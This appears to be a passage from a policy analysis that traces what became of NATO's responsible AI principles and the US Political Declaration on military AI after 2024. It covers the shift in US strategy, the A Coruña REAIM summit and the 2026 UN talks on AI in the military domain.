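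No finished standard appears to be public. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a public presentation by a NATO adviser in May 2024, nearly five months after the deadline, still listed standards, assessments and toolkits as things the board aimed to provide. Its timeline includes the board's creation but no standard. Slides are an incomplete record, and the board may have finished a version for internal use. But NATO's revised strategy, two months later, also described standards and assessment templates as work still to be done.

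The people in charge of NATO's own AI projects are supposed to assess periodically whether their work follows the six principles. No self-assessment or toolkit appears to be public, and there is no public count of how many member governments use the board's voluntary tools. The board is permanent and has a clear mandate, but outsiders have very little evidence for judging whether it has changed anything.

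### The Declaration's plenary and working groups

The State Department hosted the endorsing states on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin Gump counted 161 participants from 60 countries. The endorsers planned three working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs. These topics correspond roughly to the Declaration's measures on testing, responsible use and review by senior officials. Austria and Bahrain are not NATO members, so governments outside the alliance had some say in how endorsers would interpret the measures.

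Some activity followed endorsement. The description of an undated side event on UN Web TV mentions expert exchanges, shared best practices and capacity-building for states with less expertise. The description seems written to promote the Declaration and does not name a state that had changed its policy.

The Pentagon was meanwhile building a library of online guides to responsible AI and planned some for allies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. Its existing tools included an interactive checklist for developing AI safely, ethically and legally. Such guides could have spread American practice to other countries' armed forces much more directly than a two-page declaration. It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished the versions for allies or whether anyone abroad used them.

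There is no public sign of a second plenary in 2025 or 2026, or of a report from any of the working groups. Palayer and Bruun, with Vincent Boulanin, surveyed the previous year's diplomacy on military AI for SIPRI's 2026 yearbook. They mention the Declaration only as one of several initiatives listed in a report by the UN secretary-general. Endorsers could have met quietly, but such a detailed survey would probably have included a meeting of more than 50 governments.

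### The change in American policy

The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 redefined "responsible AI" without mentioning the department's five principles. Its first heading is "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", and it opens by citing a presidential order on keeping the country's lead in AI.

The department argues that military AI will remain a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. So the department wants to measure how quickly its forces learn and adopt new systems, and to treat those rates as decisive. On this view, slow software certification is dangerous because a rival may field better systems first.

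The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it. Because the Declaration is not a statute, the board could presumably waive a Pentagon rule that implements one of the ten measures, although there is no public evidence that it has.

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the military, on 5 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's aims as faster adoption of AI and better use of commercial and open-source technology. It also promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and clear lines of accountability. Those promises overlap with the Pentagon's older principles on reliability, governability and responsibility.

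Outside readers disagreed about the memorandum. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, dismissed its assurances about civil liberties as "lip service". Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, was more positive and highlighted an order to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Steene and Jenks had used that directive to illustrate the senior-level oversight in measure C, so the revision will affect how the United States carries out its own Declaration. It could make review either stricter or looser.

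The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The Pentagon had planned to incorporate Biden's memorandum into its responsible AI checklist. Anyone using that checklist abroad would have been relying on American policy that Washington has since replaced.

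### Whether Washington still affirms the Declaration

Two American statements at the United Nations in late 2025 come closest to showing what states did after endorsing. One, the *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, argued that secure and robust AI would reduce unintentional harm by giving commanders a better picture of events. It said that the United States continued to set "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" and rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

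The second statement followed a vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 6 November. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the committee approved two resolutions by large majorities, one of them on AI in the military domain. The United States' *Explanation of vote* called that resolution a step towards "a global governance regime". It cited the Pentagon's ethical principles as evidence of good conduct and called them the first that any military had adopted for AI in its operations. The government was still taking credit for the principles two months before the Pentagon left them out of its strategy.

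Neither statement mentions the Declaration. The omission is odd, because the diplomats also said they welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN, and the Declaration is an example of it. Since the change of administration in January 2025, the US government appears to have made no statement affirming the Declaration or withdrawing from it. It seems to have neglected the Declaration rather than repudiated it. The difference may matter little in practice to other endorsers, because the State Department convened the meetings.

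In their ICDS brief of November 2026, Eglit, Jermalavičius and Põder argue that competition with China led Washington to break with the concerns behind NATO's strategy. They describe a cultural gap between Americans who put speed first and Europeans who care more about integrating AI in a safe, transparent and accountable way.

The contrast is slightly overstated, because the White House still promises control and accountability, and the three researchers also want Europe to deploy military AI faster. Their point about procurement is more persuasive. European Allies had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with the principles both sides had agreed. If they can no longer assume this, they will have to check compliance themselves, and the certification standard that NATO was due to finish in 2023 would have been an obvious tool.

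NATO appears to have last clearly affirmed the six principles in public in its revised strategy of July 2024, and it does not seem to have withdrawn or replaced them since. But all 32 governments agreed to that strategy before the US administration changed, and it is uncertain whether they could agree to the same text today.

### The A Coruña summit

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, five months later than planned. According to Dawn, 35 of the 85 states attending signed the summit's non-binding text, *Pathways to Action*, on the day. The United States and China did not, although the United States had supported the previous summit's Blueprint for Action.

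Several delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of signing joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, thought some were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear their adversaries will not accept any.

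More states joined later. The undated list on the Spanish foreign ministry's page for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, including 24 of the 32 Allies. The eight Allies not listed are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia and the United States.

At least six of the seven European absentees, all but Montenegro, had co-sponsored the UN resolution on military AI that the United States opposed a few weeks earlier, so their absence does not necessarily mean they had turned against such texts. The American absence is easier to interpret because it fits the US vote against that resolution.

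Much of REAIM's *Pathways to Action* overlaps with the Declaration. It invites states to conduct legal reviews, train operators to understand what a system can and cannot do, test systems for defined uses and keep audit trails. It also covers some topics that are in NATO's principles but not in the Declaration, such as human rights law and certification. It proposes a national focal point for military AI, perhaps a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", which is in neither document.

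Yet the text mentions neither the Declaration nor NATO's principles. It is framed as building on the earlier REAIM documents, and it also notes the UN's work. Parts of it may well have been borrowed from the Declaration, but by 2026 these ideas were in so many documents that the overlap can't identify a source.

The list of supporters also shows that states could reach similar commitments without the Declaration. Eight of them are neither Allies nor known endorsers of the Declaration: Chile, Ecuador, Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines, Senegal and Switzerland. Depp had singled out Pakistan and the Philippines as absentees from the Declaration. Both have now endorsed similar practices in a text that the United States refused to sign.

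### The UN talks of 2026

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted the resolution that the United States had opposed in committee. Palayer and Bruun's chapter gives the vote as 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Two endorsers of the Declaration, Israel and the United States, voted against the resolution, as did Burundi, North Korea and Russia. The United States had neither opposed the previous year's resolution nor abstained on it.

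The new resolution called for three days of informal talks in Geneva. These took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 without the United States, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information, but did not agree on any of them. Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Most participants thought more talks would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states work out possible next steps for the General Assembly's autumn session.

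Many participants insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, the commitment that the Declaration's drafters had dropped in 2023 to satisfy other governments. Klare's account mentions neither the Declaration nor NATO's principles, but it is a short news report and could easily have left out a delegate's mention of either.

The talks might eventually make separate initiatives less important. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, thought the talks could become a permanent forum that would bring the scattered discussions together, but expected the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. The secretary-general's 2025 report recorded a complaint that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, risked fragmenting the debate.

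### Endorsers outside NATO

Public accounts of the plenary, the A Coruña summit and the UN talks contain no case of an endorser outside NATO adopting a defence policy or review procedure that credits the Declaration or NATO. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because diplomats seldom discuss their ministries' internal rules at these meetings. Checking whether the defence policies of Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore cite the Declaration or NATO's Principles would be a better test.

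Even a close match between a state's policy and the Declaration would not prove that the Declaration shaped the policy. Singapore's principles are older than the Declaration. South Korea helped start the REAIM summits and sponsor the UN resolutions, so its policy on responsible AI could easily have come from work it was leading.

These governments' diplomatic actions are easier to trace. The table groups the 23 publicly named endorsers outside NATO by their ties to the alliance. The figures for the UN resolution are minimums, because Palayer and Bruun's chapter lists only 50 of the resolution's 68 sponsors.

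| Tie to NATO | Known endorsers | Supported the A Coruña text | Sponsored the 2025 UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU members | 4 | 4 | at least 4 |
| Formal NATO partners outside the EU | 10 | 7 | at least 5 |
| Neither | 9 | 2 | at least 2 |
| Total | 23 | 13 | at least 11 |

Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore all supported the A Coruña text, so they stayed engaged after the United States had lost interest. That suggests their support for responsible military AI did not depend on American leadership, at least by 2026, though it does not show where their views came from. The states with the fewest ties to NATO were much less active, perhaps because they have few diplomats to spare for the subject and little military AI to regulate.

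Some governments that endorsed the Declaration still differed from the United States on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiating a new instrument on these weapons, without specifying whether it should be legally binding. They included Austria, the Dominican Republic, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama, which are all outside NATO and had all endorsed the Declaration. These five governments evidently saw no conflict between the Declaration and a treaty, although campaigners had feared that the Declaration would draw support away from one.

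Endorsers disagreed about the law as well. In the same talks, Austria argued that international humanitarian law already implies a need for human control and judgment over autonomous weapons. The United States called human control and judgment useful guidance for complying with the law but denied that they were existing legal requirements. Both countries had taken on chairing the Declaration's working groups and had endorsed its wording on "appropriate care".

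There is no public evidence that the Declaration has changed how security forces buy, test or use AI in the seven endorsing states least likely to have encountered NATO's norms elsewhere. San Marino co-sponsored the UN resolution, the Dominican Republic joined the statement on autonomous weapons, and Panama supported both that statement and the A Coruña text. Ethiopia, Liberia, Libya and Malawi are not listed as supporters of any of the three texts.
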